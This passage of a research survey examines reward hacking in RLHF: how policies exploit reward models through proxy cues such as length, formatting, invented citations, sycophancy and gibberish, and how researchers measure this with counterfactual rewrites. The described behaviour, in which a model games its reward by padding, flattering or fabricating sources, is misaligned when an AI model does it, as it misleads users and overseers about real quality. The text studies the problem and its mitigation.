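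*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds a definition of reward hacking on this idea. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. In one of the paper's examples, a traffic simulator uses average speed as a proxy for short journeys, and the two correlate among human drivers. The optimised cars blocked the motorway on-ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway fast but left everyone on the ramps stationary. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation had not been tested on such behaviour.

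They also prove a guarantee. If the proxy and the true reward have correlation r under the base policy, the true reward rises whenever the proxy's gain, in standard deviations, exceeds

$$\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$$

where χ² measures the policy's divergence from the base policy and weights rare answers more heavily than the KL divergence does. In the worked example r² is 2/3, so the gain must exceed about 0.58 times the square root of χ². When Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model with no penalty at all, its true reward, as measured by a larger reward model, fell from 16.4 to 9.2. With a well-chosen KL penalty it rose to 16.8.

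A second difference is the optimiser's objective. An attack on a classifier succeeds when the label flips, and pushing further gains nothing. A policy is optimised to raise its average score, and a linear score has no upper limit, so the two-hundredth unit of padding adds as much to the score as the first. If the policy in the worked example padded all its answers equally, every answer would score higher with no added substance, but the reward model would still rank them against one another with 80.4% accuracy. Checking the reward model's rankings on the policy's own answers would therefore not detect the inflation.

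Which cues rise depends on how they vary in the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that, under weak optimisation, the average of any property c of the answers changes by approximately

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(c,\, r)$$

where r is now the reward model's score and the covariance runs over the starting model's answers to a prompt. In the worked example, with its normal distributions, the formula is exact. Suppose that the preference data came from several models of differing ability, but the model in training writes answers that vary little in substance (variance 0.1) and as much as before in padding (variance 1). At β = 0.1, padding rises by 3.3 units and substance by only 0.67, although substance earns twice as much per unit.

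Substance still rises, however. For overall quality to fall, padding must do some harm, for example by wasting the reader's time, and each unit of padding must lower quality by more than a fifth of what a unit of substance adds. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that independent noise makes quality level off but not fall. A non-robust cue can thus explain why a policy gains score without gaining much quality, but explaining a decline in quality requires a further assumption about how much harm the cue does.

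The cues are also easier to see than the patterns that fool image classifiers, which are invisible to people. Anyone can tell that an answer is long or that it flatters the user. Developers can therefore measure these cues directly, but annotators can see them too and may like them.

That possibility undermines the original definition's assumption that the label y stays fixed while the input changes. The assumption is safe for images, since a cat with faint noise added is still a cat. But a preference label is an annotator's judgement, which might be different if the annotator saw the padded answer. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) separates two related failures. A reward model can generalise badly from correct labels, and it can also accurately learn what people approve of when that differs from what benefits them.

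### Proxy cues, rater-favoured cues, real quality and model error

Asking what happens to the annotators' labels and to quality after the policy has changed an answer gives four cases.

| Source of the high score | Predicts labels in the preference data | Predicts new labels after the policy changes it | Tracks quality after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy cue | Yes | No | No |
| Rater-favoured cue | Yes | Yes | No |
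| Real part of quality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model error | No | No | No |

Only a proxy cue fits the original definition exactly, because it is the only case where a real correlation with the label breaks when the policy acts. In the worked example, length is a proxy cue. If annotators compared the policy's padded answers, they would still choose by substance, and a reward model trained on their new labels would give length only a ninth of the weight it gives m.

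A proxy cue can be hard to recognise. Suppose that careful answers in the preference data tend to cite sources, and that the policy starts inventing citations. If annotators look up the sources, they will mark down answers with invented ones and citations will stop predicting the label, so citations are a proxy cue. If annotators never check and simply find citations reassuring, they will keep preferring answers with invented sources, so citations are a rater-favoured cue. The answers could be identical in both cases, so inspecting the text cannot show which kind of cue citations are.

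Suppose the annotators in the worked example now choose by s + p/2, valuing a unit of padding half as much as a unit of substance. The best linear score for predicting their choices becomes (m + 4l)/6.

| Annotators choose by | Padding variance | Agreement with annotators | Agreement with substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance only | 1 | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Substance only | 9 | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| Substance plus half the padding | 1 | 91.7% | 78.1% |
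| Substance plus half the padding | 9 | 93.4% | 62.5% |

When the policy spreads its padding out, the reward model gets better at predicting annotators and worse at identifying substance. Collecting new labels on the policy's answers would fix the proxy cue but not a cue that annotators themselves reward. The two cases can overlap. The reward model in the last two rows gives padding 0.8 times as much weight as substance, though annotators give it only 0.5 times as much, because length is also evidence of substance that the model cannot measure directly.

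A preference among annotators doesn't always carry over into the reward. Shapira and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a reward model that can fit the preferences exactly, the reward favours agreeing answers over correcting ones only if the average log-odds of annotators choosing the agreeing answer is positive. Suppose annotators choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and 2% of the time in the tenth. The average log-odds is then slightly negative, so the reward slightly favours correction even though annotators favour agreement in most pairs.

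Agreement with the user is hard to classify because its status depends on the claim and the annotators. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade how far each answer in three preference datasets agreed with the user. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers, the preferred answer to an invalid moral or interpersonal claim was the more agreeable one 23.4 percentage points more often than it was the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, which recruits annotators from five countries to capture differing values, the gap was −2.3 points. Agreement looks like a rater-favoured cue in the first dataset but not in the second. On valid factual claims, where agreeing is right, both gaps were positive. The answers occurred naturally and also differ in other ways, so even the 23.4-point gap doesn't prove that voters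 liked the agreement itself.

Some cues contribute to quality only up to a point. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes features that are irrelevant to a label from those that are necessary but not sufficient for it. For example, the word "not" may be necessary for one sentence to contradict another, but many sentences contain it without contradicting anything. Similarly, a mathematical proof must be long enough to include all its steps, but extra sentences don't improve it. If a reward model learns from such proofs that longer is better, the rule holds only until a proof is complete. As the policy lengthens its answers beyond that point, length stops being part of real quality and becomes a proxy cue.

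Model error involves no pattern in the preference data. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to attack leading reward models and found meaningless text that scored above good reference answers. Random tokens scored low, so the reward models don't simply overrate whatever is unfamiliar. This could be model error, but the gibberish might contain fragments that accompany good answers in the data. Testing whether it also fools reward models trained separately on the same data would provide better evidence. The attack ran without a divergence penalty, so a normally trained policy might never produce such text.

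Sparse data can produce milder errors. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) describes how a poor answer can look good by chance when the preference data barely cover it. Suppose a kind of answer would lose 70% of its comparisons but appears in only two. It would win both with probability 0.09. Among a hundred such kinds, about nine would have perfect records, and these are the kinds an optimiser searches for.

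### Spurious correlations, shortcuts and non-causal features

Much of the literature describes all these exploits as "spurious correlations". In statistics, the term means a correlation in which neither variable causes the other, and such a correlation can be stable. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which rise and fall together because the moon drives both. Anyone could safely use the brightness to predict tides, unless someone else used a floodlight to mislead them. Whether a cue is non-robust depends on who can change it, and the statistical definition leaves that out.

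Bell and Wang reviewed 65 papers and found that very few used the causal definition. Researchers instead objected to correlations that were irrelevant to the task, failed to generalise, differed from what a person would use, or did harm. These criteria conflict when applied to flattery that annotators enjoy. Such flattery is arguably irrelevant and harmful, but people do use it when they judge answers, and it generalises well to new annotators with the same taste.

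A feature can also affect a label without correlating with it. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, imagines restaurant reviews in which "pizza" correlates with praise because the reviewers happen to like pizza, although replacing the word leaves the sentiment unchanged. Negation does change the sentiment, but if it is equally common in good and bad reviews, it correlates with neither. Similarly, if both answers in every pair of a preference dataset flatter the user equally, flattery has no usefulness, however much annotators enjoy it. Eisenstein concludes that the data alone cannot show which correlations are dangerous, so people need to apply their knowledge of the task.

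The term "shortcut" comes closer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a decision rule that works on test data like the training data but fails on data of a different kind. Its example is a network that learned to tell stars from moons by position, because each shape always appeared in the same corners of the training images. A proxy cue is a shortcut in this sense, except that the policy itself produces the new kind of data and shifts it towards cases where the rule's errors raise the reward most. Whether a rater-favoured cue counts as a shortcut depends on the test, because the rule keeps working when judged against new labels from the same annotators but fails when judged against quality.

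The term "non-causal feature" is least accurate for cues that raters favour. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split the reward model's internal representation into two parts. One part predicts preferences, and the other is meant to hold attributes, such as length and sycophancy, that supposedly do not cause those preferences. They report that the method makes the reward model less sensitive to both attributes. But if annotators choose an answer because it flatters them, flattery is a cause of the label, and a method that keeps whatever causes the labels should keep flattery too.

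Having many annotators helps only if their tastes differ. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the factors common to all annotators are the intended ones. One condition is that no unwanted factor sways every annotator. If one did, it would look the same in the data as a real part of quality.

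Lamparth and colleagues define spuriousness in terms of the true reward, without relying on annotators. A feature is spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it when the prompt and the other listed features are held fixed. This definition is closer to what developers care about, but whether a feature counts as spurious can depend on which features are listed and which answers are averaged over. In the worked example, length would count as spurious if substance were on the list and as relevant if substance were left out.

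### The argument and what would refute it

The argument that non-robust cues explain reward-model exploits has three premises. Preference data contain cues that predict the label and are easy to produce, training makes the reward model respond to any predictive cue, and the policy can strengthen such a cue without improving quality. Optimisation should then exploit the cue. Each step could fail for a particular cue.

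A cue matters only if knowing which answer has more of it helps predict the label on pairs held out of training. Agreement barely passes this test in Community Alignment. Across all claims, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preferred answer was the more agreeable one only 1.5 points more often than it was the less agreeable one. If a policy trained on those data became much more agreeable, something else would probably be the cause, although a preference that is weak on average can still be strong on some kinds of prompt.

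The premise that training uses any predictive cue holds for the simple loss that Ilyas and colleagues analysed, but the results of Hermann and colleagues suggest that a real network may neglect a predictive cue that is hard to compute and overuse an easy one. The premise would be false for a given cue if the cue predicted the label in a reward model's training data but editing only that cue left the model's score unchanged.

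In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) use edits of this kind during training. They rewrite the preferred answer's surface form, measure how much its score lead over the rejected answer changes, and give less weight to pairs where it changes a lot. In their view, a longer preferred answer is harmless if its lead survives when the length is neutralised. Ordinary training gave 69.0% accuracy on RM-Bench, a test of reward models that includes deliberately misleading style. Updating the pair weights throughout training raised this to 73.1%, while fixing them before training lowered it to 66.4%. They infer that reliance on surface cues develops during training. The low figure may be partly due to the untrained model's arbitrary scores, but the comparison does suggest that one cannot tell from the data alone which pairs will lead a reward model to rely on surface cues.

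The premise that a policy can increase a cue without improving quality needs the most evidence, because nothing guarantees it for text. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that optimisers shift towards surface traits because these are easier to produce than better reasoning. This is plausible, but it has to be shown for each cue. The premise would be refuted for a given cue if independent judges found that answers with more of the cue, but otherwise alike, were better, or if the policy could not reach such answers under its divergence penalty.

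In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the true reward. They show that only trivial proxies are unhackable when every possible policy is available. This means that some policy can always exploit an imperfect reward, but it doesn't mean that training will find that policy.

Even if all three premises hold, the cue may not increase. Under the covariance formula, it increases only if, among the answers the starting model actually writes, those with more of the cue tend to score higher. A reward model might add points for length and still lead to shorter answers, if the starting model's long answers tend to ramble and lose more points for rambling than they gain for length. A cue can also increase without being rewarded directly, because it accompanies something else that scores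 well. Training a second policy against a reward model that ignores the cue but is otherwise as similar as possible can show whether the direct reward caused the increase. If the cue increases just as much, the reward model's response to it was not the cause.

Different reward models trained on the same data should also share the exploit, but Wang and colleagues' Qwen and Llama proxies did not. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) offers the argument some support from tasks outside language. Its learned rewards looked close to the true reward on the training data but misled the policies trained on them, and some of the failures disappeared once the researchers removed the irrelevant features from the input.

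## Telling what raters reward from what the reward model adds

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found that answers emphasising sustainability in the Community Alignment dataset win 34 percentage points less often than other answers of the same length. They looked at the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. Dislike of environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on the labels could still learn to penalise sustainability everywhere, even when users ask about it.

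We cannot tell from the labels alone whether annotators want a cue or only something that accompanies it, and Lamparth and colleagues point out that collecting more pairs does not solve this. A reward model's scores have the same problem. If long answers score well on average, the reward model may be responding to their length or to whatever else long answers tend to contain.

### What the labels reveal

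Labels can still show which cues are worth testing. Movva and colleagues look for these cues without listing them in advance. For each pair of answers, they subtract one answer's embedding (a list of numbers representing its meaning) from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each difference using about four of 32 features. A language model describes each feature in words, and a regression estimates how much the feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred when length is held constant.

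They applied this to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The features predicted the labels with a score of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a trained reward model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. In Community Alignment, 60.4% of annotators' written explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive ones.

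In Chatbot Arena, Markdown formatting raised an answer's win rate by 19 points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points. Some preferences reversed between datasets, so a reward model trained on a mixture of them receives contradictory signals. For example, flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and in Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF.

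The way developers generate the answers also limits what a reward model can learn. PRISM, a dataset of conversations about contested values, contains answers from 21 language models, and its pairs differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. For Community Alignment, researchers asked one model for four answers with diverse values, and the pairs differ more in topic.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to propose rules that might explain annotators' individual choices, such as "select the more polite output". An algorithm groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining rule to the pairs of outputs, and the rules that best reproduce the annotators' choices form a "constitution" for the dataset.

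Researchers looking for biases generated 400 rules from 1,000 pairs of answers, picked out suspicious ones by hand and tested them on about 13,000 pairs from AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. Where a rule applied, they counted how often annotators had chosen the answer it favoured. Annotators chose answers with numbered lists 62% to 73% of the time, depending on the dataset, and overly long answers 52% to 58% of the time. They chose answers with redundant information only 35% to 45% of the time, and vague ones 26% to 30%. If annotators liked length for itself, they would probably mind redundancy less. However, the redundancy rule applied to at most 13% of pairs in any dataset, so the results for length and redundancy come from different sets of pairs.

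Findeis et al. and Movva et al. both warn that these patterns may not be why the annotators chose as they did. Movva et al. add that a model can learn a feature even if the feature didn't cause anyone's choice.

### Rewriting an answer twice

A counterfactual pair separates the two explanations better, because its two versions differ, as nearly as possible, only in one cue. People's choices between the versions show whether they prefer answers with the cue, and the reward model's scores show whether it responds to it. In the earlier example of substance and padding, annotators would have no preference between an answer and its padded version, but the reward model would always score the padded one higher.

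Such pairs are hard to make because language models tend to change more than they are asked to. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which GPT-4o rewrote film reviews that began with a vowel so that they began with a consonant, but also corrected their spelling. One badly misspelt review's reward model score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 because the typos were gone, but the rise could be mistaken for evidence that the reward model penalises reviews that begin with a vowel.

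Their solution is to rewrite the answer twice, first removing the cue and then putting it back. For an answer y that has the cue, the estimated effect is

$$R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

where R is the reward model's score, Re(·, 0) rewrites a text without the cue and Re(·, 1) rewrites it with the cue. Both texts in the comparison have now been through the rewriter, so both have correct spelling. The misspelt review also scored −5.6 after its second rewrite, which gives an effect of zero. For answers that lack the cue, the two steps run in the opposite order.

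Reber and colleagues tested the method by taking reviews that began with a vowel and adding typos to more and more of their words. As the typos increased, estimates based on a single rewrite, or on simply comparing these reviews with the rest, moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it. On leading reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects for length than the double rewrite did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of comparing answers that differ in other ways.

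The method assumes that the rewriter's side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and that they affect the score independently of the cue. The first assumption can easily fail for length. A language model may add facts when it lengthens an answer and drop them when it shortens one, so the longer version is also more informative. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that judging the quality of the rewrites is subjective. They also note that the method measures how a reward model responds to a cue, not what happens to a policy trained against that model.

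### Five cues tested on people and reward models

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses double rewriting to compare people with reward models on the same pairs. It tests length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, which it defines as making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones.

They used 100 questions for each cue. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy they generated questions in which the user expresses an opinion, and for vagueness they used questions about research on language technology. GPT-4o wrote and rewrote the answers.

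Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Crowd workers in the United States and the United Kingdom judged the pairs for four of the cues, while the researchers judged those for vagueness themselves because that needed expertise. The researchers then scored the pairs with four reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters and asked three language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to choose between the answers.

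Write Δs_i for the score of the version with more of the cue minus the score of the other version, and let h_i be 1 if the human majority chose the version with more of the cue and 0 otherwise. The two measures are

$$\text{Skew}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i>0],\qquad \text{Miscalibration}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big|\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i>0]-h_i\,\big|$$

Skew is the share of pairs in which the version with more of the cue scores higher. Miscalibration is the share in which the model and the human majority choose differently.

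| Cue | People chose the version with more of it | Reward models scored that version higher | Agreement among the three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | about 90% | 89.5% | 80.7% |
| Vagueness | much less often than the models | about 61% | 85.7% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | 71.9% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | 77.3% |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | somewhat less often than people | 74.1% |

The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average, from 12.6% for structure to more than half for jargon and vagueness. The language models acting as judges also disagreed with people, most of all on length and vagueness. They chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time.

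Part of the 39.4% is noise in the human votes. The agreement score counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds, so it cannot fall below 67%, and three people voting at random would average 75%. The scores for length and sycophancy are no higher than that, though judges could also declare a tie, which lowers the chance figure slightly. The verdict on any single pair is therefore unreliable for these two cues, and even a perfect reward model would often disagree with it. The average over many pairs is more informative, and it shows that people tend to prefer the shorter answer.

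The skew of 47.5% for jargon means that the reward models scored the plainer version higher slightly more often than not. Their error was failing to penalise jargon as people did, not favouring it. A policy trained against them would gain little from adding jargon unless the score increases were much larger than the decreases, and skew does not measure the size of either. The reward models' choices on these pairs were also largely unrelated to people's. The two disagreed on over half of the pairs, and unrelated choices made at the rates in the table would disagree on about 49%.

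Some pairs differ in more than one cue. In the published example for vagueness, the specific answer is in prose, while the vague one is a list of labelled points. Since the reward models strongly favoured structure, part of their apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for lists. A second rewrite doesn't correct this if the lists appear only when GPT-4o makes an answer vaguer.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the difference in each cue with the choices. Averaged over the five cues, the correlation was −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models'. They describe the cues as nearly three times more predictive of the models' choices, but that ratio is hard to interpret because noise in the votes pulls the human correlation towards zero. The difference in sign is more informative, because we wouldn't expect random noise to reverse a correlation.

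To find where these preferences came from, they examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, the dataset used to train all four reward models. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. The figure was 54.4% when only one contained jargon. They concluded that reward models turn slight imbalances in human choices into much stronger preferences.

People in the experiment chose structure even when little else differed, but they rejected jargon in almost four-fifths of the isolated pairs. If the training labels reflected the choices of similar people, these results would suggest that structure is a rater-favoured cue and jargon is a proxy cue, with a small advantage in the training data that comes from whatever usually accompanies it. However, most of the training labels do not reflect the choices of such people.

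### Who labelled the training data

*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists the source of each part of the collection. The table follows that list except for WildGuardMix, which the paper describes as labelled by people.

| Part of the data | Pairs | Source of the preference |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | People |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-4 |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | A fixed rule applied mainly to GPT-4's labels |
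| Magpie (four sets) | 59,539 | ArmoRM, an existing reward model |

Liu and colleagues used only WildGuardMix's training set. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 checked and labelled most of the answers in that set, while people labelled the test set and audited a sample of 500 training items. Liu and colleagues then turned the labels into preferences by favouring answers that refuse harmful requests and answers that comply with harmless ones. They kept only the pairs that an earlier version of their reward model ranked correctly.

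People therefore chose the preferred answer in only 8.8% of the pairs. The four reward models used a later version of the data, from which Liu and colleagues had removed about 5,000 Magpie pairs that overlapped with a benchmark. People chose the preferred answer in about 9% of the pairs in that version.

The reward models' scores do differ from people's preferences, and a policy trained against them would be pushed away from what these people prefer. But the experiment cannot show that the reward models exaggerated human preferences, because those models learned mostly from ArmoRM, and a faithful copy of ArmoRM might produce the same results. Liu and colleagues noticed that ArmoRM often rated answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model above those from 70-billion-parameter ones, and adjusted its scores to compensate. The Magpie pairs also set the highest-scoring of five answers against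 the lowest, which tends to enlarge the differences in any cue that ArmoRM rewards. Scoring the counterfactual pairs with ArmoRM itself would show how much the new reward models had added.

The preference for vague answers probably did not come from people, since annotators chose them less than a third of the time in all three datasets that Findeis and colleagues tested. AI annotators can also depart from their written instructions. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to the choices of a Gemma model that was told to follow Claude's constitution. The reward model gave sycophancy a positive weight, even though the constitution explicitly discourages it.

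### How a small imbalance can become a large preference

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) gives the usual account of amplification. Across open preference datasets, annotators chose the longer answer in 56% to 63% of pairs, and the scores of reward models trained on such data correlate strongly with length. Much of the difference between the annotators' preference and this correlation could arise even if the reward model did not exaggerate the preference.

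One reason is that a label records only which answer won, while a score is graded and consistent. In the example of substance and padding, length correlates at 0.56 with the labels but at 0.87 with the score of the best linear reward model, even though that model gives length exactly the weight that best predicts the labels.

Consistency matters even more in counterfactual pairs. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers annotators whose state while labelling shifts their choices slightly, so that they pick one kind of answer 53% of the time instead of 50%. A Bradley–Terry reward model that fits these choices exactly gives that kind of answer a lead of log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12 points. If every pair had this lead, people would choose the favoured version 53% of the time, but the reward model would score it higher every time, a skew of 100%, even though it matched the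 annotators' probabilities exactly. More data would not remove the lead, because a consistent bias doesn't average out as random errors do.

Optimisation can enlarge the preference further. With β = 0.1, a lead of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the favoured version by about 3.3, so two versions that were equally likely at first end up with probabilities of 77% and 23%. Shapira and colleagues make the general point that optimisation can amplify a bias in the learned reward but does not create one.

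None of this can make a reward model prefer what people dislike. Yet Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in only 33.7%. The difference in labellers may explain this gap. The reward models may also have rewarded length because it usually accompanies good qualities, as in the padding example, and so added a preference that nobody expressed.

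Strictly, a model exaggerates a cue when it gives the cue more weight than the best prediction of the labels requires. Hermann and colleagues found this in networks trained on artificial data, but the evidence for reward models is weaker. The Skywork reward models favoured jargon in 47.5% of isolated pairs, compared with 54.4% in their training data. Some drop is expected when jargon is separated from the qualities that usually accompany it, but the figures show no sign of amplification.

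*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compares two reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. Only the later model was trained on the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo marked each answer for 19 features, and a regression estimated how many points each feature was worth. The weight on harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier model to 2.09 in the later one, while the weight on eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

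Eloquence didn't gain weight, which is evidence against the claim that training magnifies surface cues in general. Training could still exaggerate particular cues, and eloquence may not have predicted the HH-RLHF labels to begin with. The regression also uses naturally occurring answers, so a feature's weight may include the effect of other properties that accompany it.

The later model still ranked 26% of the pairs against the human label. Many of those labels may be doubtful. When GPT-4 Turbo had a preference, it agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where both reward models did, but on only 34% of the pairs where neither did. The gap could also mean that GPT-4 Turbo and the reward models share a bias.

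In a separate test on 1% of the data, Revel and colleagues changed the style of the answers while trying to preserve their meaning, and the share of pairs the reward model ranked correctly fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they tracked, only positive tone had a statistically significant effect, and it was a small one. Making the preferred answer less positive, or the rejected one more positive, raised the odds of a new error by 12% to 13%.

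Changing the labels gives more direct evidence of what a reward model learns from them. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on Chatbot Arena, where voters tend to reject refusals, and tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2. It chose the right answer 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs that most strongly showed this preference and retrained the model. Its accuracy rose to 46.2%, so the voters' choices had caused much of the problem.

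The original model had turned a 31-point disadvantage for refusals into an almost constant preference for unsafe answers. It may have amplified the annotators' preference, but accuracy can't confirm this because, like skew, it records only which answer scores higher. To test for amplification, researchers would need the annotators who labelled the training data to judge counterfactual pairs too. They could then compare the log-odds of the annotators' choices with the reward model's score differences. Score differences larger than the log-odds would show that the reward model had added something, though the excess could still reflect qualities that usually accompany the cue. To rule that out, researchers would also have to show that a smaller weight on the cue predicted held-out labels at least as well.

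## Length and formatting

Researchers have followed both length and formatting from the preference labels to the reward model's scores and on to the policy's answers.

### How much of the reward came from length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets and then trained policies against those reward models. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferred answer is the one with more upvotes on a technical question-and-answer site. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers under different instructions, such as a request for an unhelpful answer, and the instructions determined which answer was labeled as preferred.

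| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after reinforcement learning | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

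The correlations are averages over sets of eight answers to the same prompt, and the lengths are in tokens (words or parts of words). For the last row, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each bin. On WebGPT, almost all of the reward gain came from moving into bins of longer answers. Stack's share may be higher partly because the starting model's answers were already close to a length limit.

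Only WebGPT's labels come from people asked to judge answers, and those people chose the longer answer just 55.7% of the time. Yet WebGPT produced the strongest correlation between length and reward and the largest increase in length.

Part of that contrast is harmless, because scores are consistent and labels are noisy. For normally distributed quantities, a reward model that gave length exactly the weight that best predicts the labels would have a correlation with length of

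$$\frac{\sin\big(\pi(p_L-\tfrac12)\big)}{\sin\big(\pi(p_R-\tfrac12)\big)}$$

where p_L is the share of pairs in which the longer answer is the preferred one and p_R is the reward model's accuracy. In the earlier example of substance and padding, the formula gives 0.87, which is the right value. For Singhal and colleagues' datasets it gives about 0.50 each time. The Stack reward model, at 0.55, is close to that, but the other two are well above it.

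This suggests that two of the three reward models exaggerated length in the strict sense, meaning they gave it more weight than predicting the labels requires. The evidence is rough, because Singhal and colleagues measured the correlations on answers sampled from one model. Those answers may differ less in quality than the pairs in the datasets do, which would raise the correlation even for an ideal reward model.

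Their analysis of training supports the same conclusion. They tracked each pair's score difference over several passes through the data and found that most differences stayed near zero, so the reward models learned little from most pairs. The pairs with large differences mostly followed the rule that longer is better. When a reward model was confidently wrong, it had usually picked the longer answer. This fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks overuse easily extracted features.

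Singhal and colleagues also trained policies with no reward model at all. They rewarded an answer only for coming close to a target length L:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

A panel of language-model judges preferred the resulting policies to the starting models 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. For policies trained with the learned reward models, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%.

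Another comparison suggests that the judges were not simply rewarding length. The longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although those answers were longer than the ones from the length-trained policies. Training for length must have changed something else that the judges liked. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the divergence penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy lengthened its answers by being more descriptive. Without the penalty, the answers on these two datasets grew much longer still, but the win rates fell to 53% and 51%.

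### What the extra words contain

If a policy can please judges by being more descriptive, judges may prefer longer answers partly because they contain more information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split an answer's appeal into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities that do not depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of abuse. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which tends to grow with length. They estimate it by the answer's entropy given the question.

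A test of the split used 805 questions, with GPT-4 writing and judging the answers. Pasting an answer three times in a row tripled its length without adding information, and the result lost to the original more often than it won. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost, as did brief ones, while answers that covered the question more thoroughly won.

People agreed with this ranking, choosing the thorough answers over the originals 61.6% of the time and the brief answers only 10.8% of the time. When Hu and colleagues replaced the originals with answers about as long as the one being tested, people chose the thorough answers 56.0% of the time and the brief ones 29.6%. Matching the lengths moved both rates roughly halfway to 50%. This estimate of the effect of length is approximate because the new comparison answers may also have been better or worse than the originals.

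Hu and colleagues also scored the three versions with ten reward models and found that all ten put the thorough version first and the brief version last. They describe this as length bias, but people ranked the versions in the same order, so the ranking alone is not evidence of a mistake.

In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people chose the shorter version about two-thirds of the time. The two results are compatible. GPT-4o lengthened existing answers in that experiment, while Hu and colleagues asked for answers that covered more of the topic. People probably welcome extra words that tell them something they want to know and dislike the rest. How much they want to know also depends on the question. When a user asked only whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 chose a very long discussion and people chose a shorter one.

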